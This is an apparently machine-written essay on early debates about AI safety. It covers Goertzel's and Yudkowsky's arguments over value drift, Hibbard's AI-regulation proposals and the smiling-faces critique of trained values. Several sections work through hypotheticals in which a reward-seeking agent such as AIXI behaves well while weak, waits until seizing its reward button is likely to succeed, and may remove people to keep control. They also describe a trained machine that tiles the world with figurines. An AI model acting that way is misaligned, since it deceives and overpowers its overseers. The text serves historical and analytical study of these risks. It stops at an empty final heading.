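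Small losses of this kind can add up. Suppose each rewrite preserves 99 per cent of the agreement between the AI's judgements and its makers', and nothing corrects the errors. After a hundred rewrites, 37 per cent of the agreement is left. If each rewrite preserves 99.9 per cent, about 90 per cent is left. The repair mechanism in Yudkowsky's 2001 design could in principle stop such losses from accumulating, but Goertzel's objection extends to it. The repairs depend on the AI's concept of what the programmers meant, and in a mind like Novamente that concept, like every other, gets its meaning from its links to other concepts. A second goal of never changing the idea of Friendliness would not help much either, because the node for Friendliness could stay the same while everything that gave it meaning changed.

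Goertzel suggested human company as a possible remedy, since people who often talk to one another tend to keep the same definitions, and an AI living among friendly people might keep theirs. He did not claim this was certain to work. When asked what would happen to the values in his own scheme after many rewrites, he wrote that it was "anybody's guess". He believed builders would understand these problems much better once they could experiment with moderately intelligent systems, still below the human level. Until then, he thought, nobody could make definitive claims about the right method.

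### Whether experience would come in time

Yudkowsky attacked that last step in early 2003, in a long exchange with Goertzel on the AGI list. He said Goertzel believed that an informal theory of AI morality was enough to start with, since the programmer would learn the rest by raising a young AI. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it missed how uncertain he was. He accepted that builders might one day need a systematic theory to proceed safely, but he thought no one could yet say that they would, or knew enough to write one. He expected to find out by experimenting.

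Yudkowsky answered that experiments might never reveal the need, because some mistakes in a builder's basic assumptions lead to behaviour that looks right until it is too late to correct them. He gave the example of a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve only at a steady, linear pace. This programmer builds a completely selfish AI and punishes it whenever it fails to cooperate. While the AI depends on him, cooperating is in its interest, so it cooperates, and he concludes that his theory is right.

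Later the AI becomes clever enough to notice that the programmer is wrong on both points. It makes up a plausible account of how trade between humans and AIs will enrich everyone, and tells him this is its current thinking. Then it offers to design a much better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later the whole solar system is "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky thought this last stage would take far less than a year, but he wrote "a year" because Goertzel disagreed with him about the speed of self-improvement.

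Goertzel agreed that something like this could happen, but he had found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that would let him estimate how likely it was. He also rejected the claim that a moral AI had no significant chance of arising by accident, and said that no published argument supported it. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not published one. His conclusion came from a theory he had not written down, which would take a book to explain. According to this theory, a moral AI must contain some critical piece of information too long to arise by chance, and its builders can get that information only from existing humans or by repeating human evolution in impossible detail. He thought an AI merely good enough to leave people alive would be about as hard to make.

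He asked Goertzel to treat him like a physicist whose reasoning is too long to follow. A listener can check whichever of the expert's conclusions are checkable, and use the results to decide how far to trust the rest. This is a reasonable way to deal with expertise, but it meant that Goertzel's trust had to rest largely on a few examples. Goertzel had an equally awkward problem. If safety required a theory, and nobody could develop one without first building fairly capable systems, then his programme of experiments required him to take the risk before he could measure it.

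### AIXI as a test case

Yudkowsky offered AIXI as an example that both of them could check. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent by Hutter, who later supervised Legg's doctorate. It draws on algorithmic complexity, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and reinforcement learning, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Marcus Hutter*. Because AIXI is completely defined, its defenders cannot answer an objection by promising to add a feature later. Yudkowsky complained that builders did this all the time when he criticised their systems.

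The agent and its environment take turns. At step *k* the agent performs an action *a*ₖ and receives an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. The agent does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program *q* that could be producing what it sees. It gives each program the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. The weight *w* of a whole sequence of observations and rewards, up to a final step *m*, is the sum over all programs that would output that sequence in response to the agent's actions:

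w(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The agent then chooses its next action by

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ)

The first "max" covers the actions the agent can take now, and the Σ after it sums over the observations and rewards that might follow. Each later pair does the same for the next step, through step *m*. AIXI picks the action that leads to the most total reward on average, assuming that it will also choose well later and that simpler environments are more likely.

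Suppose a cleaning robot with this design has received a reward each time it cleaned a room. That history fits both a 20-bit program in which cleaning always earns a reward and a 30-bit program in which the rewards stop tomorrow. The shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so the robot expects the rewards to continue. If they do stop, the shorter program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum.

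Nobody can run AIXI, because it has to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hutter also defined a bounded version, AIXI-*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* that run within time *t* per step. According to messages in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, it can be proved to be as intelligent as any other program of that length, apart from constant factors that may be enormous. It finds the best program by searching through all of them. There are about 10³⁰ programs of exactly 100 bits, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

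The first of Yudkowsky's two claims about these agents was that people could easily solve a certain kind of physical problem for full reward while AIXI-*tl* could not. Legg, who was following the exchange, guessed that he meant mathematical statements of the kind Kurt Gödel had used to show the limits of formal proof. Yudkowsky said no, and expected AIXI-*tl* to beat humans easily at recognising those. His example was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players always does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A person playing against an exact copy can reason that they will choose alike, and so cooperate. AIXI-*tl* takes far longer to run than any program it considers, so it never considers an environment that contains another AIXI-*tl* and cannot reason this way. Goertzel wrote that he did not see this and did not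 believe it.

The first claim was about AIXI's competence. The second was about safety, and it would hold even for an agent without AIXI's weakness in competence. Yudkowsky said that AIXI would wipe out the human species if Goertzel used his strategy of teaching and observation on it, and that Goertzel had not noticed this.

### Cooperation until the odds are good

AIXI aims only to maximise reward. Its teachers want it to learn that helping people is good, so whenever it helps, they send a reward through some physical channel, such as a button. During the lessons, helping people and getting the button pressed always go together. Once AIXI can take control of the button, it can get reward without helping anyone and no longer needs its teachers' approval.

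Suppose cooperation earns 0.9 per step, because the teachers are not always satisfied. Full control of the button earns 1.0 per step. If the agent tries to seize control and fails, the teachers shut it down and it earns 0 from then on. Let *p* be its chance of success. An attempt is worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

per step, and cooperation is worth 0.9. The agent cooperates while *p* is below 0.9 and makes its attempt when *p* rises above that. In a laboratory, where *p* may be one in a thousand, the attempt is worth 0.001 and the agent behaves impeccably. Its teachers can repeat the test as often as they like and get the same result.

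An agent that expects to grow stronger will wait even longer. If it has 1,000 steps left and a 92 per cent chance of success, an immediate attempt is worth 0.92 × 1,000 = 920. If waiting 100 steps would raise that chance to 99 per cent, waiting is worth 100 × 0.9 = 90 for the steps spent cooperating plus 0.99 × 900 = 891 for the rest, a total of 981. The agent therefore keeps behaving well after an attempt has become worthwhile, and its teachers see a longer record of good behaviour before the attempt.

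A higher reward for cooperation only raises the threshold. At 0.99 per step, the agent waits for a 99 per cent chance of success. The teachers could remove the advantage of control by giving the full 1.0 at every step, whatever the agent did, but then the agent would learn nothing from the reward.

The danger comes from what the agent does to keep the button, since it could seize it without killing anyone. Suppose the agent has a million steps left, and leaving people free carries a 1 per cent chance that they will take back the button halfway through. It then stands to lose 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 units of reward on average, and it will remove the people if doing so would lose it less than that. The reasoning is the same as in Minsky's Goldbach example, except that the agent's goal is reward rather than proving a theorem.

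Yudkowsky gave a short version of the same reasoning a few months later, while criticising a different proposal. In a passage quoted in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he says that the trained AI will appear to work as long as it lacks the physical ability to do otherwise, or "calculates it cannot win such a battle once begun".

### Goertzel's reply and the bearing on Novamente

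Yudkowsky proposed that Goertzel count AIXI as a "practice loss" if he had failed to see the danger in it. He said Goertzel did not have to stop working on Novamente, but only to accept that he was not yet ready to create a superhuman AI. Yudkowsky said he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

Goertzel declined, writing that he had not thought hard about AIXI and had no time to do so that week. He had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about possible funding, and then had a paper on genetics to finish. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was a poor guide to what he and his team would notice about Novamente, which they understood far better. He hoped to spend 80 per cent of his time on AGI proper in a couple of years, instead of 30. Yudkowsky replied that being overworked did not make ignorance less dangerous, and that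 Goertzel's lack of time to think about the question was evidence that he was not ready.

Goertzel had a fair point that someone may understand a machine he has designed and still miss a flaw in a mathematical abstraction he has only glanced at. Yudkowsky thought the test was valid because AIXI is so simple. He argued that anyone who knew concretely how to make a mind safe should be able to look at AIXI and see whether the necessary structure was there.

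The argument does bear on the plan to learn by watching. An AI that has come to care about people and an AI that only wants the reward for pleasing them will behave alike while they are weak, so good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of which kind it is. Novamente sought to satisfy its PleasureNode, and its teachers were to be able to satisfy it directly, so the argument applies to it. The same objection applies to Goertzel's other safeguard, constant contact with friendly people, because a reward-seeker would also act friendly until it no longer needed to.

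Novamente might not have behaved like AIXI, which always finds the best plan. Goertzel's program pursued several goals at once with methods that often failed, and much of its pleasure was to come from new patterns inside its own network, which it could get without taking anything from people. Training might also have given it a lasting attachment to living things, as Goertzel hoped, instead of to the reward signal. The AIXI argument cannot show whether this would have happened, because AIXI always pursues the sum of future rewards and never acquires new aims from its training.

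An imperfect system may also reveal the danger by trying to seize control too early. If it estimates its chance of success at 95 per cent when the true figure is 10 per cent, it will make an attempt that has a 90 per cent chance of failing in front of its teachers. In that case, experiments on weaker systems could reveal the problem, provided that ability rises slowly enough for people to see a failed attempt and act on it before another succeeds. Goertzel's programme therefore depended on a gradual rise in ability, which he had expected in 2000 but no longer took for granted in 2002.

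Hutter's own view lay between the two. In his book on AIXI he wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He also considered whether AIXI would hack directly into its reward feedback. He thought it would probably resist, as most people resist hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. Yudkowsky later claimed that, after discussions with people at SIAI, Hutter had come to accept that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying this and called these mainly open questions.

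Treating AIXI as a machine in a laboratory raises a further difficulty. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a built-in barrier between the agent and the world, through which only sensory data and actions can pass. A real computer is a physical object that its surroundings can alter or destroy, and AIXI's mathematics does not account for this. Participants in *failures of an embodied aixi*, a LessWrong discussion, disagreed about how much such an agent could learn about its own hardware from experience. An agent that did not understand that it could be switched off would misjudge the risks of a rebellion and might rebel sooner.

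### The statement of January 2005

Goertzel continued developing Novamente, and Yudkowsky did not change his mind about it. In January 2005, a month after the appeal for $80,000, Yudkowsky wrote on SL4 that if Novamente succeeded, "we all die". Wei Dai, who hosts an archive of the list, quoted the statement on LessWrong in 2010. By then SIAI had employed Goertzel as its director of research. He published a rebuttal of its position, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010).

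Yudkowsky's prediction is stronger than the AIXI argument supports. That argument gives a reason to distrust good behaviour in a system that seeks reward. Concluding that death is certain also requires the claim that a tolerable outcome has no real chance of arising by accident, which Yudkowsky said in 2003 he drew from unpublished theory. The prediction was also conditional, so only a working Novamente could have tested it. In March 2005, Novamente's module for probabilistic reasoning was still a prototype that handled simple test problems fairly well when its input knowledge was in a simple enough form.

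## Hibbard's case for regulation and Yudkowsky's reply, 2003

Goertzel doubted that a project without a theory was sure to end in disaster. Hibbard was nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, and put the probability of unsafe AI close to 1 if governments did not regulate it. But he worried less about builders who misunderstood their machines than about the organisations that would own those machines. On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted a critique of SIAI's published guidelines to SL4 and the AGI list. Yudkowsky replied within six hours, and the argument went on for three weeks.

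### Who would own the dangerous machines

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) expected individual researchers to make the breakthroughs and thought many of them would want their work to benefit everyone, but he did not expect them to keep control of it. He predicted that they would publish their ideas, sell them or develop them for an employer, or that a government would seize the work and forbid publication, as the American government had done with cryptography in the 1970s. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) gave the example of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government took over the project and threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised it.

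The most powerful AIs would therefore run on the "$5,000,000,000 computers" of wealthy organisations rather than the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. Hibbard thought the danger would come from AIs that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. Companies that owned such AIs would reward them for increasing profit, and governments would reward them for increasing political or military power. For example, a company whose AI talked every day with a hundred million customers might reward it for how much they spent, and the AI would learn which confidences led to a sale.

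Hibbard wanted a broad public movement to push elected governments into regulating AI, with an agency to monitor its development. He compared such regulation to the rules that stop powerful companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

Yudkowsky had argued against such rules in his 2001 book. He expected a committee to enforce whatever sounded most plausible to it, which would be some "unbreakable" restraint on the AI. The committee would see most of his own design as a set of loopholes, including the feature that lets an AI treat its programmers' words as evidence of what they want. He thought a review board could do good only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it would disrupt all the others. He compared a Friendliness law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning programs built from self-contained parts. Such a law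 could make someone who did not grasp the idea write code that looked modular but probably was not. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI. He preferred to trust the brightest researchers. Hibbard replied that trusting individuals' good intentions had proved dangerous throughout history.

### Three objections to the theory

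Hibbard also criticised the design itself. SIAI's guidelines required an AI to judge its own goals using words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", but did not define these words. Hibbard thought that wealthy organisations would supply whatever definitions suited them. For example, an arms manufacturer could build an AI that treated mercy as a mistake and still follow the guidelines exactly.

In a reply that Hibbard keeps on his website, Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete. He wrote that a finished theory would use only things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations that the AI knows how to perform. But he had not meant the guidelines to restrain unwilling builders, and he saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on someone who opposed it. He was more afraid of a builder who misunderstood what their own definitions did.

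The next objection was to the definition of Friendliness. Yudkowsky's book divides a human mind into three layers. The "panhuman" layer is the mental machinery that nearly everyone shares. The "gaussian" layer consists of quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as the strength of an emotion. The "personality" layer holds an individual's beliefs. The AI was to base its morality on the panhuman and gaussian layers of all humanity, so that its programmers' opinions would not count. Yudkowsky expected selfish wishes to cancel out, because each person's wishes favour someone different. If 5 per cent of people each thought it fair to have the whole solar system, their claims would conflict and would not outweigh the other 95 per cent's preference for equal shares.

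Hibbard pointed out that only a superintelligence that knew most of humanity well could apply this definition. Until then, the AI would learn from whatever values its owners chose. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not act in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said. Hibbard agreed about limiting young AIs, but noted that this one would need access to many people to find the layers. It could perhaps learn about people from records, without any power to affect them. Yudkowsky conceded that the theory would remain unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI.

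Hibbard's last criticism was that SIAI's model of intelligence relied on Bayesian reasoning, the revision of probabilities in light of evidence, which he thought necessary but not sufficient. In his view, reasoning grows out of reinforcement learning, because a learner has to work out which of its earlier actions earned a later reward. A chess player who wins after forty moves, for example, has to work out which moves led to the win. Yudkowsky took Hibbard to be proposing non-Bayesian reasoning, compared that to a perpetual motion machine, and said reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning.

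Hibbard replied that he had never said "non-Bayesian". He meant that SIAI had put parts of a theory of intelligence into its theory of safety. For example, the guidelines required an AI to model how it came to exist, which he argued any sufficiently intelligent system would do anyway. Designers could make an AI's learning accurate and choose its values, and he thought safety depended mainly on the values.

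Durant Schoon, who defended SIAI in a message that Hibbard also preserved, thought an AI should understand why it has its values, so that it could work them out again if something corrupted them. Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values. An AI needs a standard to judge one set of values better than another, and that standard is itself a value. This objection reveals a gap in Yudkowsky's 1999 argument about an AI that starts with no goals. It is a weaker objection to the 2001 design, which starts from what the programmers intended, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a mistake about their intentions.

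### Accident and brute force

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong thing. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, and "the problem is people doing it by accident". He argued that a company that tried to build an AI to maximise its profits would not get one that served it, because the AI would not understand its instructions as the company did. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values, he added, could just as well choose values that were fair to the whole species.

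Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but he attributed the danger to their power rather than their owners. With enough computing power, people who did not understand intelligence might still produce it by brute force, trying enormous numbers of possibilities. He added that "Friendliness, of course, cannot be brute-forced".

Yudkowsky does not explain that "of course" in his reply, but his argument about AIXI a few months earlier suggests a reason. A search needs a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. Intelligence is easy to test for, because an intelligent program solves problems that others cannot, but Friendliness is not if a selfish program behaves well while it is weak. If one program in a billion is intelligent, and one intelligent program in a thousand is Friendly, a computer that tries a trillion programs will find about a thousand intelligent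 ones, including perhaps one that is Friendly. All of them will behave well in the laboratory, so a builder who picks one and releases it has one chance in a thousand of a good result. A computer ten times as fast will find about ten times as many of both kinds, which leaves the builder's chance unchanged.

Yudkowsky concluded that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researcher already understood enough to have written them. He could imagine rules simple enough for anyone to follow safely, but he could not write them and thought they might be impossible. On this view, the guidelines SIAI had already published were of little use except as an introduction for people willing to study the theory behind them.

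The brute-force argument also supports limiting computing power, although Yudkowsky did not use it that way. Officials could enforce a limit without being able to recognise a Friendly design, and it would stop the people he described from trying enough programs. His 2001 book contains a partial answer to this case for regulation. He expected processors to keep improving whatever governments did, which would bring AI within reach of states that ignored the rules, then of smaller groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". A limit could therefore only delay AI, and he feared that it would benefit those least likely to care about Friendliness. The value of the delay would depend on how long it lasted and how quickly the theory advanced in the meantime.

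### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's proposals depended on, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered the next day.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, like any other technology. | He never said "short-term". An intelligent system understands the long-term effects of what it does. |
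| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on computers and on algorithms. Powerful organisations will get hold of the essential algorithms. |
| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI. Everyone's systems improve gradually at about the same rate. | "Where did this come from?" His book discusses the training of young AIs and how AIs evolve. |
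| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | The public expects them to do this for nuclear power. It will not be simple for AI either. |
| Officials can understand which design choices matter to society, and the conflict of interest over them matters more than the builders' greater competence. | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

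The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks, because reactor inspectors can rely on physics that predicts what a reactor will do, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody had such a theory for minds. But Hibbard also wanted to require designers to prove to regulators that their designs were safe. If nobody could, everyone, including SIAI, would have to wait for a licence. The law would then hold every builder to the rule Yudkowsky had adopted for himself in late 2002, not to proceed until he knew it was safe. The plan could still fail as Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 if inspectors accepted a plausible but wrong proof.

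### Hard takeoff or soft

Goertzel suggested on 23 May that the main division was over how fast AI would take off. In a passage that Hibbard quotes, he wrote that a soft takeoff would leave time for regulation and careful peer review, the possibilities Hibbard was exploring, and that much of what SIAI was saying made more sense for a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

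Hibbard expected intelligence to rise very fast eventually, so Yudkowsky's list was wrong about him on that point. But he thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that the rapid rise would come years or even decades after them. He said that no current research was making real progress on connecting words to experience, and that a program cannot reason intelligently about horses unless the word is linked to how horses look, sound and smell. Even after that was solved, a machine would need long experience to develop good judgement, as people do. In the meantime, intelligent machines would frighten the public and governments would act. He thought regulation would be counterproductive in 2003, when nothing was close to real intelligence.

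This timetable fails if, as Yudkowsky assumed, a machine can go from its first signs of real intelligence to superintelligence in a few weeks. Hibbard acknowledged that a government that waited for those signs would then act too late. Schoon had already said that no regulatory guidelines would help if a machine's intelligence rose that rapidly. Only rules already in force could help, and Hibbard thought it was too early to introduce them.

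Yudkowsky's argument is no stronger on Hibbard's assumptions. If decades separate the first intelligent machines from superintelligence, many systems of limited power will work for their owners in the meantime. A profit-seeking AI that did only roughly what its company intended could still make the company rich for years without killing anyone, so people would have a great deal to fight over. Yudkowsky partly conceded this, saying that programs with major social effects but no capacity for rapid self-improvement were not the kind of AI he worried about, and that he might write the matter off as "ordinary politics".

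Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about more than the speed of takeoff. Hibbard's fear is most serious if the takeoff is hard and the first organisation to reach it knows how to make an AI do what it wants, because that organisation gets everything. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered creating a moral mind would use that skill for something "so small and mean". He also thought such a person would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma well enough to find a way to cooperate. He offered no evidence for either claim. Although he had stopped assuming that talented builders would notice the danger, he still assumed that anyone who solved the problem would be fair.

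Hibbard also argued that the person who understands the machine may not be the one who controls it. Yudkowsky replied that SIAI was a non-profit organisation and that he was not for sale at any price. This did not answer Hibbard's point, because a government could seize the work without buying it.

### The draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. He said that every advocate of AI regulation so far had failed this challenge. Hibbard replied three days later with a draft, warning that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement.

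The draft covered any machine that learns, meaning that its responses change over time, and that can perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second. It required such a machine to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. The machine's rewards would come from an algorithm that experts in human behaviour had trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵, which a single AI processor can now reach. He wanted unregulated machines to be fast enough for uses such as weather forecasting but too slow for intelligence far above the human level. He gave a large computing facility as an example of where AI would first appear, and it ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 4 per cent of the threshold.

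He described two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit, except for harmless applications that inspectors had exempted. The project would resemble the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, with competing designs and enough money to draw talented people away from illegal work. Since there are few chip factories, the government could require a device in every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N*. The device would detect when the chip was working in a large cluster and stop it unless the owner had an inspection certificate. The police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. The milder one would also allow licensed private projects, with inspectors embedded in their design teams.

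Hibbard named several developments that could upset the plan. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million build a computer that performed 10³⁰ operations per second. Saddam Hussein might spend huge sums on a million PlayStations and some brilliant designers. Or Novamente might reach human-level intelligence at 10¹¹ operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the limit and too slow for even the chip controls to apply. This last case is close to Yudkowsky's worry that a small group would succeed through better code. The computing limit would be more effective against brute-force projects than against a seed AI.

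The European Union's AI Act, whose inspection powers took effect in August 2026, also uses computing power to decide which systems need the closest attention. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at Hibbard's limit would need over 300 years to perform that many. Article 92 lets the EU's AI Office evaluate such a model or appoint experts to do so, and request access to its source code. Hibbard's inspectors would have been in the design team from the start, and his law would also have prescribed the machine's values.

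Yudkowsky objected, in a reply that Hibbard quotes, that an AI could satisfy that prescription with quintillions of tiny mannequins, an early form of the later argument about smiling faces. He added that if he were given to passing regulations, he would ban Hibbard's reinforcement design as "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

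The chip controls and inspections could operate without any rule about happiness, so the mannequin objection does not affect them. But the objection shows how regulation could make matters worse. Builders who disagree about values will make different mistakes, and one builder may be right, whereas a law that imposes one mistaken theory makes every lawful project fail in the same way.

### The charge of contempt for democracy

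Yudkowsky thought the draft proved his point about politics. In the same message, he wrote that Congress could not understand how little it knew, that democracy had "known bugs", and that Hibbard had just demonstrated one that would be fatal in a singularity. A week earlier, another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, had written that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. Hibbard posted excerpts from both messages on his website.

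Hibbard cited both as evidence of SIAI's contempt for the democratic process, which he traced to contempt for the general public. This attitude reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements that claim to serve humanity but despise ordinary people always cause misery when they get power.

Hibbard had picked out a few harsh lines from a long discussion, in which Atkins and Yudkowsky were making different arguments. Atkins dismissed the public's judgement in general. Yudkowsky argued that winning an election does not make anyone right about how a mind works, which is true of any technical question. He also wanted the AI's morality to represent the whole species, so he was excluding the public from the machine's design but not from the values it would act on. But people would have had to take his word for that. Hibbard thought that anyone who respected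 humanity enough to want a safe singularity for it should also seek its consent, and that people resist changes forced on them.

Hibbard kept up this criticism after the exchange ended. In 2005 he accepted that SIAI's newer theory no longer relied on undefined terms such as "valid" and "good", but complained that it still included advice to ignore politics. Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, objected that an upcoming conference had no speaker who would call for regulation. James Hughes (2006), in a reply under the same title, agreed that the regulatory approach had received too little attention.

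The same day, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether SIAI intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone but a government would enforce its design. Yudkowsky had written in 2003 that nobody could enforce Friendly AI on a builder who opposed it, which left SIAI to either persuade the other builders or finish before them.

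## The smiling-faces argument over trained values, 2001 to 2006

Hibbard took the rule about happiness in his 2003 draft law from a magazine column he had written two years earlier. Yudkowsky later used that column as his published example of a well-meant design that would end in disaster. In June 2006 the two men argued about it on the mailing lists for ten days.

### Happiness as the reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) turned from his usual subject, visualization, to machines that could converse with billions of people at once. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. He did not think laws like Asimov's could control them, because every law is ambiguous and needs a judge to apply it. He pictured a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give the machines emotions instead, by which he meant the values that reward or punish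 a learner.

"Relatively simple machines" would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as a permanent source of reward. These machines would gain reward when people were happy and lose it when people were unhappy. They would also learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and those predictions would count as reward too.

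Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people. If three people have happiness scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, and it rises to 0.85 if the third person dies. He therefore took a mother's love as his model, since a mother values each child and gives most attention where it is needed. He also wanted the machine to have no values in its own interest. If it valued being with people, it might force its company on them, so he suggested rewarding it when they wanted to be with it. These precautions concern whose happiness counts and how much, and they all assume that the machine has recognised happiness correctly.

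### From mannequins to a galaxy of faces

Yudkowsky attacked that assumption in May 2003, arguing that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's draft law. He also mentioned "euphoride", an imaginary drug that would give real people the required expressions.

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky's argument described a machine reacting to its immediate circumstances, and that an intelligent machine would consider long-term effects. It would learn that happiness goes with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, whose love for its mother starts from warmth, milk and smiles and grows into something much richer. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He added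 that the argument would count against any definition of values in terms of things a machine can observe.

Hibbard's example of his wife can support either side. He would refuse the tape recording because he cares about his wife and values the sound as a sign of how she is. Someone who cared only about the sound would have no reason to refuse. A baby may at first care only about the sound and later come to care about the person, but the 2001 design fixed the source of reward permanently.

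Yudkowsky (2006) gave the best-known version of his objection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and which came out in 2008. He presented Hibbard's proposal as a technical failure, meaning that the code would not do what its programmer thought. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If it would, a superintelligence that took its reward from the network might leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

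Suppose a machine has a recogniser that scores each object from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles a happy person, and the machine's reward is the sum of the scores. A smiling person scores 0.95, because real faces are often in shadow or half turned away. A painted figurine with a wide, evenly lit smile scores 0.99. Keeping one person happy takes 100 units of material and energy, and making a figurine takes one. With 1,000 units, the machine can keep ten people happy for a reward of 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, or make 1,000 figurines for a reward of 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.

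In the laboratory the machine cannot make figurines, so it earns its reward by pleasing people and passes every test. Once it controls a factory, the same recogniser and planning lead it to make figurines instead.

A figurine can score lower than a person and still be the better way to raise the total score. Because it takes a hundredth of the resources, it only has to score more than 0.0095, a hundredth of the person's 0.95, so a recogniser that gave figurines only 0.05 would still be unsafe. If the builders reward the average score instead of the total, the difference in resources matters less, but the figurine's slightly higher score of 0.99 is then enough to favour it, because each person added to a world of figurines lowers the average.

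### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and kept the rest for testing. The network classified all the test photographs correctly, but then did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

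The story may not be true. In *Magical Categories*, a later essay on the dispute, Yudkowsky wrote that he had seen several versions and never found an original source. He had already noted in a footnote to the 2006 draft that it might be apocryphal, and he kept the footnote in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), which reprints part of the chapter. Colin Allen, who wrote a comment for the same volume, remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and thought that it "hardly enlightens". He also complained that Yudkowsky jumped to a superhuman machine without explaining how anyone would get there from a trained network.

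*Magical Categories* contains a better argument, which does not depend on the story. A picture of four pixels, each black or white, has 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. A concept labels each version "yes" or "no", so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, six remain, and 2⁶ = 64 concepts still fit the teacher's labels. For each remaining picture, 32 of those concepts give "yes" and 32 give "no". Yudkowsky counted the concepts for a picture 256 pixels on a side, which has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ versions and therefore 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ concepts.

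How a learner treats a picture it has never seen therefore depends on both the labels and its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some of the remaining concepts over others. In the tank story, both "tank" and "cloudy" fitted the labels, and the network learned "cloudy". The count shows that such a mistake is possible, but not how likely it is. Children also learn what a smile is from a limited number of examples, yet they come to agree with one another about most cases.

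### The exchange of June 2006

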